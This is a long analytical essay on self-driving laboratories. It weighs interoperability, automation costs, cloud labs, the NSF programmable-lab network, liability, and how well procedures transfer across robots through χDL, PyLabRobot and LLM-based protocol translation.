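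In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King disagrees about the history. King's robot Adam studied the functions of yeast genes in the 2000s. It stated competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. The roadmap's statement is about recent agents built on language models, while Adam worked on one organism with background knowledge that people had prepared. But if Adam counts, a machine completed the whole cycle long before language models, in a narrow field where a robot could run the decisive experiment. That would suggest that the difficulty of verification depends heavily on the subject, since it is easier to test whether a yeast strain grows than to prove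 that a crystal is new.

### Why checking also needs portable data

People who stress interoperability can reply that a second laboratory must be able to obtain the data and repeat the procedure to check a result. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's measurements from published graphs. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the data, so they recovered the measurements by adding the calculated curve to the plotted difference between measurement and calculation. They also had to estimate the effect of the X-ray instrument's settings, which they did not have. They acknowledged that the reconstructed data were of lower quality than the original. A standard file with the raw pattern and its metadata would have saved this work and removed one possible objection to their conclusions.

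Checks for novelty have a similar problem. Di Gianluca and colleagues made a compound of yttrium, tin and copper that turned out to be already known. It was in the main database of known inorganic crystals, but the Materials Project, one of the sources of their predictions, still labelled it "theoretical". A reliable link between the two databases could have ruled the compound out before they made it.

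A repeat experiment needs even more information. Suppose laboratory A reports the EC50 of a new drug, and laboratory B, whose liquid handler still picks up 10% too little at every transfer, gets a value 32% higher. Without calibration records from both sites, nobody can tell whether A made a mistake or B failed to reproduce the procedure. Verifying A's result is therefore partly an interoperability problem, because B has to run the same assay correctly on its own equipment before its result can support or contradict A's.

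But sharing everything can spread a mistake. If a second laboratory had copied the A-Lab's analysis software along with its recipes, it could have misread the same X-ray patterns in the same way and appeared to confirm the discoveries. The critics reached a different conclusion from the same measurements because they considered known disordered materials that the software had missed. A useful check therefore needs shared data and procedures but an independent analysis. For materials such as the tin oxide, it also needs a different kind of measurement.

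## The case that cost and organisation are the limit

A laboratory can have compatible instruments, skilled staff and a good planner and still choose not to automate, because automation wouldn't pay for itself. Scientists change their procedures often, and many run each version only a few dozen times. The way research is organised makes this worse, because a group that spends time making its method easy for other laboratories to reuse gets little in return, however much those laboratories save.

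Mahajan saw signs of this at well-funded biotechnology start-ups, where large liquid handlers stood idle and the guides said nobody really used them. A shortage of machines would not easily explain this. The automation engineers Mahajan spoke to thought that, with enough engineers, they could automate nearly everything in an average laboratory. Getting a procedure to work often took them hours, and perhaps weeks if it was very unusual. Several of the 16 people who contributed to the essay run automation companies, so they may underestimate the difficulty.

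Some lab work may never reach the volume that automation needs. *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail* (Carroll, 2026) lists tasks from a PhD. Robots can now do some of them at scale, such as cloning genes. Others included freezing samples under high pressure for electron microscopy, crossing plants, measuring fabric dyes and cracking a coconut. Carroll thinks this mixture is typical, especially for people who study plants, animals or fungi.

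### When automation pays for itself

Automation pays when

b × N > C

where C is the cost of integration, b the saving per run, and N the number of runs before the procedure changes. If integration costs $200,000 and each run saves $50, a laboratory needs 4,000 runs to break even. If integration costs $5,000, it needs 100. These figures are illustrative, as are those in the table, which uses the same saving of $50 per run.

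| Runs before the procedure changes | Total saving | Result if integration costs $200,000 | Result if it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2,500 | Loses $197,500 | Loses $2,500 |
| 400 | $20,000 | Loses $180,000 | Gains $15,000 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | Gains $300,000 | Gains $495,000 |

A group with 400 runs should automate only at the lower price, and a group with 50 runs should work by hand at either price. If coding agents cut the cost of integration this much, a lot of low-volume work that keeps changing would become worth automating. The cost argument therefore depends partly on integration staying expensive, and to that extent it agrees with the interoperability argument.

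Mahajan's example covers only the cost of setting up one procedure on machines that already work. Forty hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $4,000, which is 40 cents a run over 10,000 runs but $80 a run over 50.

The distinction matters because a laboratory can keep using its drivers when its procedures change. If it spends $200,000 on drivers and uses them for 40 procedures, one after another, each procedure costs $9,000, made up of $5,000 for drivers and Mahajan's $4,000 for set-up, and breaks even after 180 runs. A laboratory that changes its procedures often can still automate profitably if it keeps using the same machines.

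Cheap integration does not lower the price of the machines, though. erikaaldendeb's *Automation is coming to life science* puts the price of an acoustic liquid handler, which moves droplets with sound, at about $300,000, plus $30,000 a year for service. If the machine lasts ten years, it costs $60,000 a year in total. If each run saves $50, it needs 1,200 runs a year to pay for itself, even when connecting it is free. University laboratories also struggle to keep skilled operators, because students often graduate around the time they have learned to use the robot well.

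The saving per run may also be small. In a comment on Mahajan's essay, the manager of an academic biotechnology laboratory wrote that success there is 80% preparation, 15% documentation and 5% execution. After two weeks of using an AI agent to draft procedures and turn dictated notes into journal entries, the manager estimated that it doubled or tripled the work done each week. This is one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, a laboratory like this one can gain more from AI that handles the paperwork than from connecting its instruments.

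However, counting only the labour saved undervalues automation for very large experiments. Testing 10,000 compounds at eight concentrations takes 80,000 wells, which few laboratories would attempt by hand. For experiments of this size, b has to include the value of results that laboratories would otherwise not get.

### Who pays to make a method portable

Suppose laboratory A could save ten other laboratories $3,000 each by spending $10,000 to tidy its drivers, write out its procedure in full and test both on other machines. The ten laboratories would save $30,000 in total, but A would receive none of that saving. A therefore has no financial reason to do the work unless a funder pays or the ten laboratories agree to share the cost.

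Techpolitik's *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence*, a newsletter article written from an investor's point of view, calls this a commons problem. It argues that the technical pieces for moving procedures between laboratories largely exist but the incentives don't. Laboratories can't spare money to fit systems they don't control, and instrument makers have reasons to keep customers tied to their products. The article probably overstates how much of the technology exists, given how many physical details affect even a simple dilution, but its claim about incentives doesn't depend on that.

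Universities are also poorly organised for building self-driving labs. Canty, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, point out that the people who build these labs need to know both automation and the pitfalls of their own science, but universities usually teach robotics and chemistry in separate departments. They add that industry wants to see impressive, relevant systems before it pays for more, while researchers need money to build them. They think support has to come from outside this cycle to get it started.

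### One large laboratory instead of many compatible ones

A large central facility could avoid most of the interoperability problem. It would buy uniform equipment, connect it once and run everyone's experiments on it. Scientists would send samples and code, so nobody would need to make one university's machines work with another's. In the dose-response example, laboratories A and B would both order the assay from the facility, so B would not need to port A's version.

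Centralisation also solves the problem of volume. If 40 groups each need an assay 100 times, a facility that serves them all reaches 4,000 runs. Its staff are permanent technicians rather than students who leave. A busy facility can also make its own supplies, which lowers its prices and attracts more work. Mahajan cites an estimate by Keoni Gandall, a former laboratory-robotics founder, that making enzymes and cells in-house and filling each sequencing run would more than halve the cost of producing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA.

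An organisation that runs out of laboratory space can build a copy of its laboratory. Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments remotely for customers, did something similar with Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Scientific Operations*, a Carnegie Mellon Cloud Lab job advertisement, the university's laboratory in Pittsburgh uses the same software as Emerald's in Austin, and either site can run all the same operations. Copying a laboratory can spread methods without any agreement between manufacturers, although the advertisement doesn't establish that both sites get the same results.

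Uniformity also has a scientific drawback. If the shared facility's liquid handler draws 10% too little liquid, laboratories A and B will get the same wrong EC50 and may take the agreement as confirmation.

#### How cloud laboratories have fared

Transcriptic, founded in 2012, let customers specify experiments through a website and ran them with robots and some human help. It later merged with another company to form Strateos. Mahajan says Strateos folded in 2023. In April of that year, the company announced that it was moving from running shared laboratories to designing private ones at customers' sites. It said it had just finished multimillion-dollar design projects for two of the 20 largest drug companies. Either way, the shared laboratory did not become the general service its founders had planned.

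The engineers Mahajan interviewed doubted that technology was the main reason, since the machines then were not very different from today's. Gandall, who used Transcriptic, recalled having to buy an enzyme from one supplier, ship it to the facility, pay to have it moved into suitable tubes, and then work out the rest of the procedure. By then he might as well have done the experiment himself. Another user found it hard to tell his own programming errors from Transcriptic's. The investor Shelby Newsad thinks the company tried to offer so many kinds of experiment that it could not make any of them easy.

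Plasmidsaurus, which mostly sequences plasmids, is the usual contrast. Customers post a tube and get back a sequence. The laboratory manager who commented on Mahajan's essay says Plasmidsaurus has completely replaced the university's own sequencing service because it is cheaper and faster. This supports centralising standard, frequent work, but it is much weaker evidence for centralising procedures that change every month.

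Private facilities haven't always lasted either. Strateos ran an 11,500-square-foot robotic laboratory in San Diego for Eli Lilly. In September 2024, four years after launching it, Lilly sold most of it to the contract research company Arctoris, which moved the automation to Oxford, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris*. Arctoris bought the machines to run more experiments for its clients, so they evidently still had value.

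Emerald has survived as a stable business, but it is not growing quickly. When The Guardian toured its laboratory by remote-controlled robot in 2022, more than 100 instruments filled about 15,000 square feet, and a few staff loaded samples and reagents. According to Techpolitik, it now has over 200 types of instrument under one software system. Mahajan puts its workforce at about 170 throughout the two years to early 2026, and notes that new customers have to contact the company before they can use the laboratory.

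In 2021 Carnegie Mellon University expected to finish its $40 million cloud lab in summer 2022, but the lab opened in spring 2024. Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023) describes a 16,000-square-foot facility with more than 200 instruments. *A new frontier of science* (2024), a presentation about the university library's work on the project, lists tasks that remained after opening, none of which involves connecting an instrument. Scientists needed training, the software had to allow open sharing of procedures and data, and the university needed policies and a way to fund people's use of the lab.

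### Laboratories that companies build for their own use

Several companies are now building laboratories for their own research, where they control the equipment, the software and the choice of experiments. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first funding round and Lila Sciences raised $235 million, both in 2025. Techpolitik describes both as betting that owning everything from the robots to the AI models removes the need for shared standards. Ownership would remove that need only within each company, and if either finds a valuable material or drug, it has little reason to make its methods easy to copy.

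These sums reflect what investors expect, and a laboratory can spend a lot of money before it produces much. Ginkgo Bioworks has more results. In its protein campaign with OpenAI, it tested 36,000 conditions over six rounds, according to Mahajan. Ginkgo builds its laboratory from carts that each hold an instrument, a robot arm and a section of track. A customer can link several carts to move samples between instruments. Ginkgo sells the carts to drug companies and uses them to run experiments for clients.

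The carts make automation easier to extend but are very expensive, so Mahajan thinks they mainly help organisations that already run thousands of experiments a week. For a small group, they raise the number of runs needed to break even. Mahajan suspects Ginkgo may end up running a large cloud laboratory itself, after drug companies have paid for much of the development.

AI developers have also started to build laboratories. In September 2026, Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area where Claude will control robots for some tasks (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, citing Reuters). Although Anthropic can afford its own laboratory and has developed a standard for connecting instruments, it plans to leave some of the work to outside partners.

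If company laboratories grow, the number of automated experiments could rise quickly while interoperability between institutions hardly improves. That would count against the claim that interoperability limits how much science gets done, but not against the claim that it limits how widely methods spread, because outsiders would still be unable to run the companies' methods.

### Distributed laboratories and the US test-bed

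In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, a workshop report, Canty, Bennett and colleagues want to keep open the options of a central facility and a network of smaller laboratories. They accept that a central facility attracts investors more easily and wastes less effort on duplicate systems. But it may react too slowly when research needs change, and specialised instruments that only a few people will use are hard to justify there. Its standard procedures may also restrict what visitors can study. A network of smaller laboratories can specialise and respond faster, but it needs much more coordination.

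At a Carnegie Mellon University workshop on a national network, one speaker pointed out that campuses already have laboratories full of instruments, and that planners should first find out what happens in them. A network that uses these instruments avoids much of the cost of buying new ones but has to handle all the differences between them.

Canty and colleagues also suggest mixtures of the two. A group could develop a procedure on a cheap, simplified copy of a facility's equipment and send only the finished version there. Or it could build an unusual instrument to the facility's specifications and connect it there. Both arrangements make interoperability a requirement again, because the procedure has to work on the expensive equipment as well as the cheap copy, and the instrument has to work with the facility's other equipment.

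The United States is now paying for a large test of the distributed approach. In *Test Bed* (2025), the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for proposals for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories" that outside researchers could use remotely. It planned up to six sites, with at most $20 million each over four years and about $100 million in all. Only existing facilities could apply, and they could not spend the money on buildings. In July 2026, NSF awarded $380 million to 20 teams, an average of $19 million each. The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, is adding at least $20 million, partly to standardise metadata and data across the network.

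The nodes cover fields from biology to metals and electronics. Penn State leads a group of 21 partners. Boston University (2026) describes its node as a way to run experiments for researchers across the country. Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry will receive up to $20 million (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*).

The award conditions address the commons problem. Each node has to offer its instruments through open, standard interfaces and work with the others on common procedures, metadata and data standards. Some experiments are supposed to run across several nodes. NSF also expects some users to try a procedure at a node before buying the same equipment for their own laboratories, which would let methods spread by copying.

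If procedures still don't transfer between the nodes after four years, lack of money and incentives will be a poor explanation. If they do transfer, the cause will be harder to identify, because the nodes will have received money, common standards and a duty to cooperate together. NSF requires each node to plan how it will operate after the award ends. Whether users or universities then pay to maintain the common interfaces will be a good test of how much they value them.

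### Property, permission and liability

Even when a shared experiment makes financial sense, institutions have to agree on who may do what, and secrecy is one obstacle to agreement. A student paper on Transcriptic, published by Harvard, warned that the company would have to convince customers that its staff and systems could keep their intellectual property from competitors. This may be partly why drug companies asked Strateos for private laboratories.

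Physical materials also make a self-driving laboratory harder to share than a computer. Canty and colleagues point out that the laboratory consumes and produces materials, and that funding agreements may restrict who can buy or own them. If laboratory A's agent orders a new compound from laboratory B, and B's grant pays for the ingredients, both may have a claim to any leftover compound. Credit is easier to settle in principle. Canty and colleagues suggest giving each laboratory a permanent identifier that papers can cite, although this would not credit the people who keep the laboratory running.

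Laboratories also need certification for hazardous materials, dangerous processes and sensitive data. A central facility may find it easier to get certified but needs more certificates, because it handles more kinds of work. A small laboratory needs only a few certificates but may be unable to afford the required safety equipment. An agent looking for an available instrument therefore has to check what the host laboratory may legally handle as well as what its machines can do.

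The AISLE researchers' concern about delegated authority suggests that permission for the agent itself remains unsettled. NSF requires its nodes to develop secure access and monitor use to prevent misuse of the equipment. Monitoring could conflict with secrecy, because a host can't judge whether an experiment is dangerous without knowing something about it.

Liability is even harder to assign when an agent's command causes damage. Suppose A's agent sends B's robot arm a command to load a plate, and the arm hits the plate reader. The command came from A, B entered the arm's position limits, and an agent may have written the driver. A detailed log could show what happened, but A and B would still need a prior agreement on who pays for each kind of mistake.

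The number of agreements can grow as the number of drivers does. If 20 institutions each negotiate separately with all the others, they need 190 agreements. They could instead all sign one common agreement, though getting 20 legal departments to accept it may take a while. A central facility can offer every customer the same contract.

Legal work also belongs in the break-even calculation. If an agreement between A and B costs $20,000 in staff time, integration costs $5,000, and each run saves $50, they need 500 runs to break even. They would still need 400 runs if a coding agent did the integration for free.

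## How much of the work is integration

The disagreement starts with how much of a project's time integration takes. If the share is small, faster integration can't raise output much, however tedious the work is. If it is large, integration may be the bottleneck, but that also depends on how much it can be sped up and how often a laboratory has to do it.

### What a given share can save

Suppose integration takes a share s of a project's total time and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

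speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. Even if k is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − s). With perfect interfaces, a laboratory that spends 10% of its time on integration can work at most 1.11 times as fast, and one that spends half its time on integration can work at most twice as fast.

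In a hypothetical 12-month project, a group spends 5 months on integration, 1 on planning, and 6 running experiments and checking the results.

| Change | Months the project now takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Integration takes no time | 7 | 1.71 |
| Integration becomes ten times faster | 7.5 | 1.60 |
| Planning takes no time | 11 | 1.09 |
| A better planner halves the experiments | 9 | 1.33 |
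| Integration takes no time and a better planner halves the experiments | 4 | 3.00 |

Planning takes only a month, so a better planner saves time almost entirely by reducing the number of experiments. To save as much time as removing integration would, it would have to cut running and checking from six months to one. That sixfold reduction is the median in Adesiji and colleagues' review.

Running and checking is the longest stage in this example, so doubling its speed would give an overall speed-up of 1.33, compared with 1.26 for doubling the speed of integration. Integration is the better target only if it is much easier to shorten. This is plausible, because a coding agent may write a driver ten times as fast as a person, while cells still take as long to grow.

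The formula holds only when the stages follow one another. Suppose a chemist needs four months to refine the assay at the bench while an engineer spends the five months on drivers. If no drivers had to be written, the project would still wait for the chemist and would finish only one month sooner.

### What materials scientists named as their slowest step

The most direct survey evidence comes from the Toyota Research Institute, which collected 102 responses from materials researchers in spring 2023. In the survey, 55 experimentalists named the step that limited the speed of their work. *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) sorts their answers into seven categories: sample preparation, experimental set-up, synthesis, cell assembly, measurement, data, and integration, which it defines as developing software and hardware frameworks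 and interfaces.

Several people named integration, in answers such as "compatibility between different instruments" and "integrating new instrumentation". Others named tasks as different as making battery cells, preparing polymers and measuring thin films. Hung and colleagues conclude that the automation a laboratory needs depends on its own workflow. If so, materials science may have no single bottleneck. Of those who answered, 64% wanted their slowest step automated. Some of the others thought that step needed an expert or would be too hard for a robot, or that their real bottleneck lay outside the laboratory.

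The integration category only roughly matches interoperability. It includes "defining error-free, robust, and reliable protocols", much of which is bench work. Moving materials between instruments, which is often a problem of physical fit, counts as experimental set-up instead.

The wording of the question matters more, because it probably led the survey to understate integration as an obstacle to automating. The survey asked for the slowest step in the respondent's "current workflow" and gave two examples, both about preparing samples (*Supplementary Information*, 2024). Someone who carries samples between instruments by hand has nothing to integrate, so integration can't be the slowest step in their current work, even if it is the reason the work is still manual. Of the 57 experimentalists who finished the main part of the survey, only 13 rated themselves experts in laboratory automation,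 while 31 had some experience and 13 had very little, so most had probably never tried to build a full loop.

Recruitment may have biased the results in the opposite direction. The institute sent links to groups it already worked with and advertised on LinkedIn, Twitter and materials-science Slack workspaces, so the respondents probably knew more about automation than most materials scientists. They also answered before coding agents could do much of this work, and biologists might answer differently.

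Before the survey, the institute interviewed people who had already automated laboratories. They said single operations such as heating and mixing are often simple, but linking automated steps is hard. Their account supports the view that interoperability limits scaling for people who build loops, although it comes from a handful of experts.

Figures from the drug industry are even less precise. R&D World reports a survey of 856 biopharmaceutical researchers in which 30% named poor integration among the main problems with their platforms and 31% named lack of flexibility, though a common problem doesn't necessarily take much time. The same article reports that moving data takes 15–25% of the time, a figure from an analysis sponsored by Sapio Sciences, which sells laboratory software. Eliminating that task would speed up the work by a factor of 1.18 to 1.33 at most, but integration also includes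 drivers, grippers and everything else that has to fit together.

### What builders report

Very few builders have published how many hours or people integration took compared with chemistry, planning and upkeep. Most describe which parts were hard, and their answers differ.

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a search over ten variables that took Liverpool's mobile robot eight days. The group had needed about two years to set up the robot, according to ChemistryViews, so preparation took about 99% of the time to the first result.

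Much of that preparation went into making the robot reliable rather than into integration in the narrow sense. Andrew Cooper, who led the project, told Chemistry World that it took a year to get from several failures a day to running for days at a time. The robot performed about 6,500 operations in the eight-day search, or roughly 810 a day. At that rate, going from three failures a day to one every four days means raising the success rate per operation from 99.6% to 99.97%. A common command language would do little to prevent failures of grip or placement.

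How much time better integration could have saved depends on how much of the two years counts as integration. If all of it does, removing it would have made the project about 92 times faster. If the group would have needed the year of reliability work anyway, the project could have been at most about twice as fast.

Cooper also said that adding an instrument to a hardwired system can take a year, which is why the group chose a robot that uses instruments much as a person does. The group's later work suggests that this choice made the software easier but still left a lot to build. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) automated the synthesis of paracetamol in a one-litre reactor. Most of the devices accepted simple serial commands, and the group could use an existing driver library from Lee Cronin's group at Glasgow. The reactor and its sampler were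 harder because they worked only through the manufacturer's program, so the Liverpool software had to operate that program through its on-screen interface.

No commercial device could add 20 grams of powder to the reactor, so Brass and colleagues built one. They also put a motor on a hand-operated valve, designed a filtration unit and printed a new vial holder with enough room for the gripper. The system then made three batches in 21 hours without a failure, but only after "extensive optimization and fine-tuning". They think that one robot serving five reactors could eventually make 12 times as many batches a week as a chemist. They say the present system isn't robust enough for that, because it can't detect when it has put something slightly out of place.

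At Argonne, the hardest part was finding a measurement that a robot could make. The chemists wanted solvents in which the charged molecules of a flow battery would last longest, and they had to keep air out for the whole experiment. Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the path to autonomy*, describe four attempts:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects unpaired electrons | Reliable, but 15 combinations took four months of instrument time |
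| Benchtop nuclear magnetic resonance with a robotic sample changer | Standard airtight tubes didn't suit the gripper, and the spectra needed too much human interpretation |
| Gas chromatography | Air leaked in through punctured seals, so the robot had to keep preparing fresh samples |
| Two plate readers in a nitrogen-filled glovebox | 768 samples a week |

Some solvents dissolved the plastic plates used in the plate readers, and condensation on the seals distorted the readings. By the end, buying chemicals limited throughput, because the study needed about 150 of them and the group had to order more than half, often from small suppliers. The planner made the search only two to three times as efficient as a well-designed random trial. In the hypothetical 12-month project, that would make the work 1.33 to 1.5 times as fast, a smaller gain than removing integration would give.

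Robertson and colleagues conclude that the digital component is "often the easiest part", which is good evidence against the idea that software integration is always the largest part of the work. Still, some of their problems were with physical interoperability, such as the tubes that didn't suit the gripper. The software may also have been easy because somebody had already done the work. Two co-authors, Rafael Vescovi and Tobias Ginsburg, had earlier helped design Argonne's modular system for connecting instruments.

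Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite view in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, writing that building hardware is hard but "pales in comparison to the challenge of integrating hardware". Their paper grew out of discussions at a 2022 conference and includes no time records, so this is an informed opinion. The disagreement may come partly from differences in the kind of science. A group whose instruments already make the right measurement mainly has to connect them, whereas Argonne's chemists had to find a suitable measurement first.

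AI agents may already be changing these proportions. Bai and colleagues gave an agent the publication, photographs and device interfaces of an existing flow-chemistry platform. In about 90 minutes, the agent built a virtual copy of the platform and a model of its 28 fluid channels. In 12 test runs of 5 to 10 minutes each, after calibration on the real equipment, the model predicted to within 1.4 seconds when liquid would pass a sensor. But an operator had to help the agent work out how deep to lower a needle, and some devices failed without reporting an error. Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering effort such agents save.

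### First builds, repeat campaigns and new laboratories

Most integration work comes at the start, so its share of the time depends on what a laboratory does afterwards. The table extends the hypothetical project, assuming a week of software updates and small repairs to the links before each repeat campaign, and only a month for a new laboratory to calibrate and check a method that already works elsewhere.

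| Case | Integration | Planning | Running and checking | Integration's share | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First build and first campaign | 5 months | 1 month | 6 months | 42% | 1.71 |
| Second campaign on the same equipment | 0.25 | 1 | 6 | 3% | 1.04 |
| First build and five campaigns | 6 | 5 | 30 | 15% | 1.17 |
| New laboratory adopting the finished method | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% | 6.00 |

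A second campaign takes little work to set up only if it needs the same machines to do much the same things. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* describes a platform for enzyme reactions that its builders developed from their earlier work on solid-phase extraction, a way of purifying samples. Although they already had experience with a self-driving laboratory, the new use took substantial hardware and software development. The platform connects six devices and a custom-built workbench. A laboratory that changes its kind of experiment every year may therefore have to do new integration work each time.

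A new laboratory also needs more than drivers. *Behind IvoryOS* reports that free drivers now exist for pumps, heaters, balances and robot arms, but that working laboratories are still difficult to build and share. It attributes this difficulty to the lack of standardised software above the drivers. The paper was written by the developers of IvoryOS, who have an interest in that diagnosis because their open-source orchestration program is meant to fill the gap.

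Newcomers also have to learn how to do this work. Maroulis, Waynor and colleagues (*A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab*, 2026) say that a first system requires programming, robotics and scientific knowledge, and brings little immediate gain. Many researchers look for a ready-made commercial system instead, but often can't afford one. The guide includes plans for a cheap liquid handler and tutorials for running it. Its authors also warn that most experimental methods need a lot of refinement, calibration and validation before they give reliable data. If those steps took a new laboratory five months instead of the one month in the table, integration's share would fall from 83% to 50%, and the largest possible speed-up from 6 to 2.

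Coding agents would help the new laboratory most. If they made integration ten times faster, as the MHS pilots suggest they might, a new laboratory could adopt the method in 1.5 months instead of six. A laboratory building its first system would finish in 7.5 months instead of 12, and a common standard that removed the remaining integration work would then speed up that project by only another 7%.

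Integration can therefore be the bottleneck in spreading methods to new laboratories even if it does not hold back output much at established ones. In the example, a laboratory that runs five campaigns would finish them only 1.17 times as fast with perfect interfaces, but an outsider could start using the method in one month instead of six. Total output would rise much more only if many outsiders then automated.

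## What happens when a procedure moves to another laboratory

The estimate that a new laboratory could adopt a finished method in one month assumes that the method still gives the right answer on the new machines. Few groups have tested this by running one procedure on different equipment and comparing the results. Groups more often check only that the procedure runs.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

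A result is repeatable if one laboratory keeps getting it with the same equipment, and reproducible if other laboratories get it with theirs. In *Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions*, Canty and Abolhasani (2024) describe repeatability as the spread of one set of results and reproducibility as the overlap between several sets.

Statisticians put the two together in one formula. If results vary by s_r between repeats in one laboratory, and the laboratories' own averages vary by s_L, a single result from a randomly chosen laboratory varies by

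s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

Suppose an EC50 has a standard deviation of 5% between repeats in one laboratory and 20% between laboratories. A single result then has a total standard deviation of 20.6%. If every laboratory averages 16 repeats, the contribution from repeats falls to 1.25%, but the total only falls to 20.0%. A laboratory that repeats an experiment on its own equipment therefore learns very little about whether other laboratories will agree with its result.

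In the dose-response assay, laboratory A might measure EC50s between 95 and 105 nanomolar. Laboratory B, whose liquid handler picks up 10% too little at each transfer, would get about 125 to 139. Both laboratories have a repeatable assay, but their results don't overlap. A chemist comparing drugs that differ tenfold in potency can ignore this 32% difference, but a planner that pools the two laboratories' results has to account for it. Canty and Abolhasani point out that a reaction can also give the same yield in two places but a different mixture of products.

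A self-driving laboratory can test repeatability without involving another laboratory, so testing usually starts there. In *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025), a laboratory searched for a recipe for gold particles about 5 nanometres across, then repeated its 41st experiment at the end of the campaign. The two scattering patterns, which depend on the particles' size and structure, were broadly consistent. The developers left for later the harder test of repeating the experiment with changed components or different hardware.

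### A chemical synthesis on four set-ups

The best-known attempt to move chemical procedures between robots is the chemical language XDL, usually written χDL. The Cronin Group at the University of Glasgow developed it alongside the Chemputer, a modular synthesis robot. A χDL procedure describes operations such as adding a liquid or separating a mixture, and software then compiles it for particular hardware (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025, *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*). The language can also express simple decisions. One program neutralises a sample by repeating a step until the sample meets a condition or the program reaches a limit on attempts.

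In 2024 Rauschen and colleagues tested whether χDL procedures would work on machines other than the one they were written for. They ran three synthesis projects on four hardware configurations in two laboratories. The Cronin Group's announcement says standardised procedures can "seamlessly traverse" robots, laboratories and national borders. However, *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review of autonomous experiments, reports that differences in materials, drying and crystallisation still needed investigation, and that people did some of the operations by hand.

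Canty and Abolhasani describe two of the differences. In the first, the procedure called for the same amount of water to stop a reaction on a Chemputer and on a system with a Kinova robot arm, but the two systems added different amounts, and the products came out in different proportions. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules by their response to a magnetic field, revealed the change.

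The second difference arose between two Chemputers that used different techniques to crystallise an intermediate product. One recovered 87% of it and the other 47%. Later steps use only what this step recovers, so the laboratory that recovered 47% would need 1.85 times as much starting material to make the same amount of final product. But crystallisation is partly random because it depends on when the first crystals form, so some of the gap might have appeared even between two runs on one machine. Only repeated runs on both machines could separate the effect of technique from chance.

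These results still support χDL as a way to share procedures. Chemists could move a synthesis to another robot without rewriting it from scratch, as the interoperability position predicts. The 40-point gap in yield shows how much the outcome can depend on details that the instruction "crystallise" does not specify.

Computer scientists have encountered a milder form of this problem. A program can find the midpoint of two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. For 30,000 and 20,000 the answer should be 25,000, but a machine that stores numbers in 16 bits cannot hold the sum, and the program returns −7,768. Canty and Abolhasani cite a sorting program with an error of this kind that went unnoticed for years. The instruction was mathematically correct, but its result depended on the hardware. Chemists face many more such dependencies, and a wrong yield is harder to recognise than a negative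 midpoint.

### One program for several liquid handlers

PyLabRobot, the open-source software from Wierenga and colleagues, does for pipetting robots roughly what χDL does for synthesis. It reduces liquid handling to four basic commands: pick up a tip, draw up liquid, dispense it and drop the tip. Separate software for each make of robot, including Hamilton, Tecan and Opentrons, translates these commands. Laboratory B could therefore keep most of laboratory A's program and describe its own deck.

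Most of the published tests concern the code. Wierenga and colleagues use automated checks, which need no robot, to confirm that each instruction produces consistent commands for a machine and, where possible, that the software sends them correctly. They also confirmed that descriptions of Hamilton's plates and racks work on an Opentrons robot and vice versa, which is evidence that the geometry transfers between the two systems.

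The group's two demonstrations used real liquid. In one, an Opentrons robot painted users' pictures in watercolour on a grid of 12 by 8 wells. In the other, a robot and a plate reader played the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to their neighbours, with violet dye marking the living ones. Both require many correct movements but not accurate volumes. A well that received 10% too little dye would presumably still count as alive, whereas the same error in the dose-response assay would shift the EC50.

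The software may hide a difference between robots. If a user leaves some settings blank, the translation software for each robot fills in suitable values. This makes a program easier to move, because a Hamilton and an Opentrons need different settings for the same liquid. But laboratory A's program could draw up a thick liquid at one speed in A and another in B without either speed appearing in the shared code. The program also tracks how much liquid each well should contain, but it calculates this from the commands rather than measuring it.

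To test whether the assay gives consistent results across makes of robot, researchers would have to run it several times on each make with the same drug, cells and plate reader, then compare the EC50s. Wierenga and colleagues did not do this. The transfer between two Argonne laboratories is also stronger evidence about the control software than about the biology.

### Written procedures that AI translates

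Most laboratories have their procedures in ordinary language, not in χDL or Python. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate such procedures into commands for a robotic platform at the Korea Institute of Machinery and Materials (*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation*). One model turns the text into a structured list of steps, and fixed rules convert the list into commands. A second model then compares the commands with the original text and flags mismatches for correction. An instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 commands.

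Choi and colleagues tested this on 30 procedures for ELISA, a common method that uses antibodies to measure a substance. They scored each translation against an answer key written by experts and subtracted points for invented steps. Before any correction, GPT-5 scored 99.8%, GPT-4.1 scored 93%, and the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 7%. Correction raised GPT-5's score to 100%. It also helped the weaker models when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the translations, but hardly at all when GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick did, because those two approved faulty translations too easily. Translating this kind of procedure into commands for a known robot is therefore close to solved, at least with a strong model.

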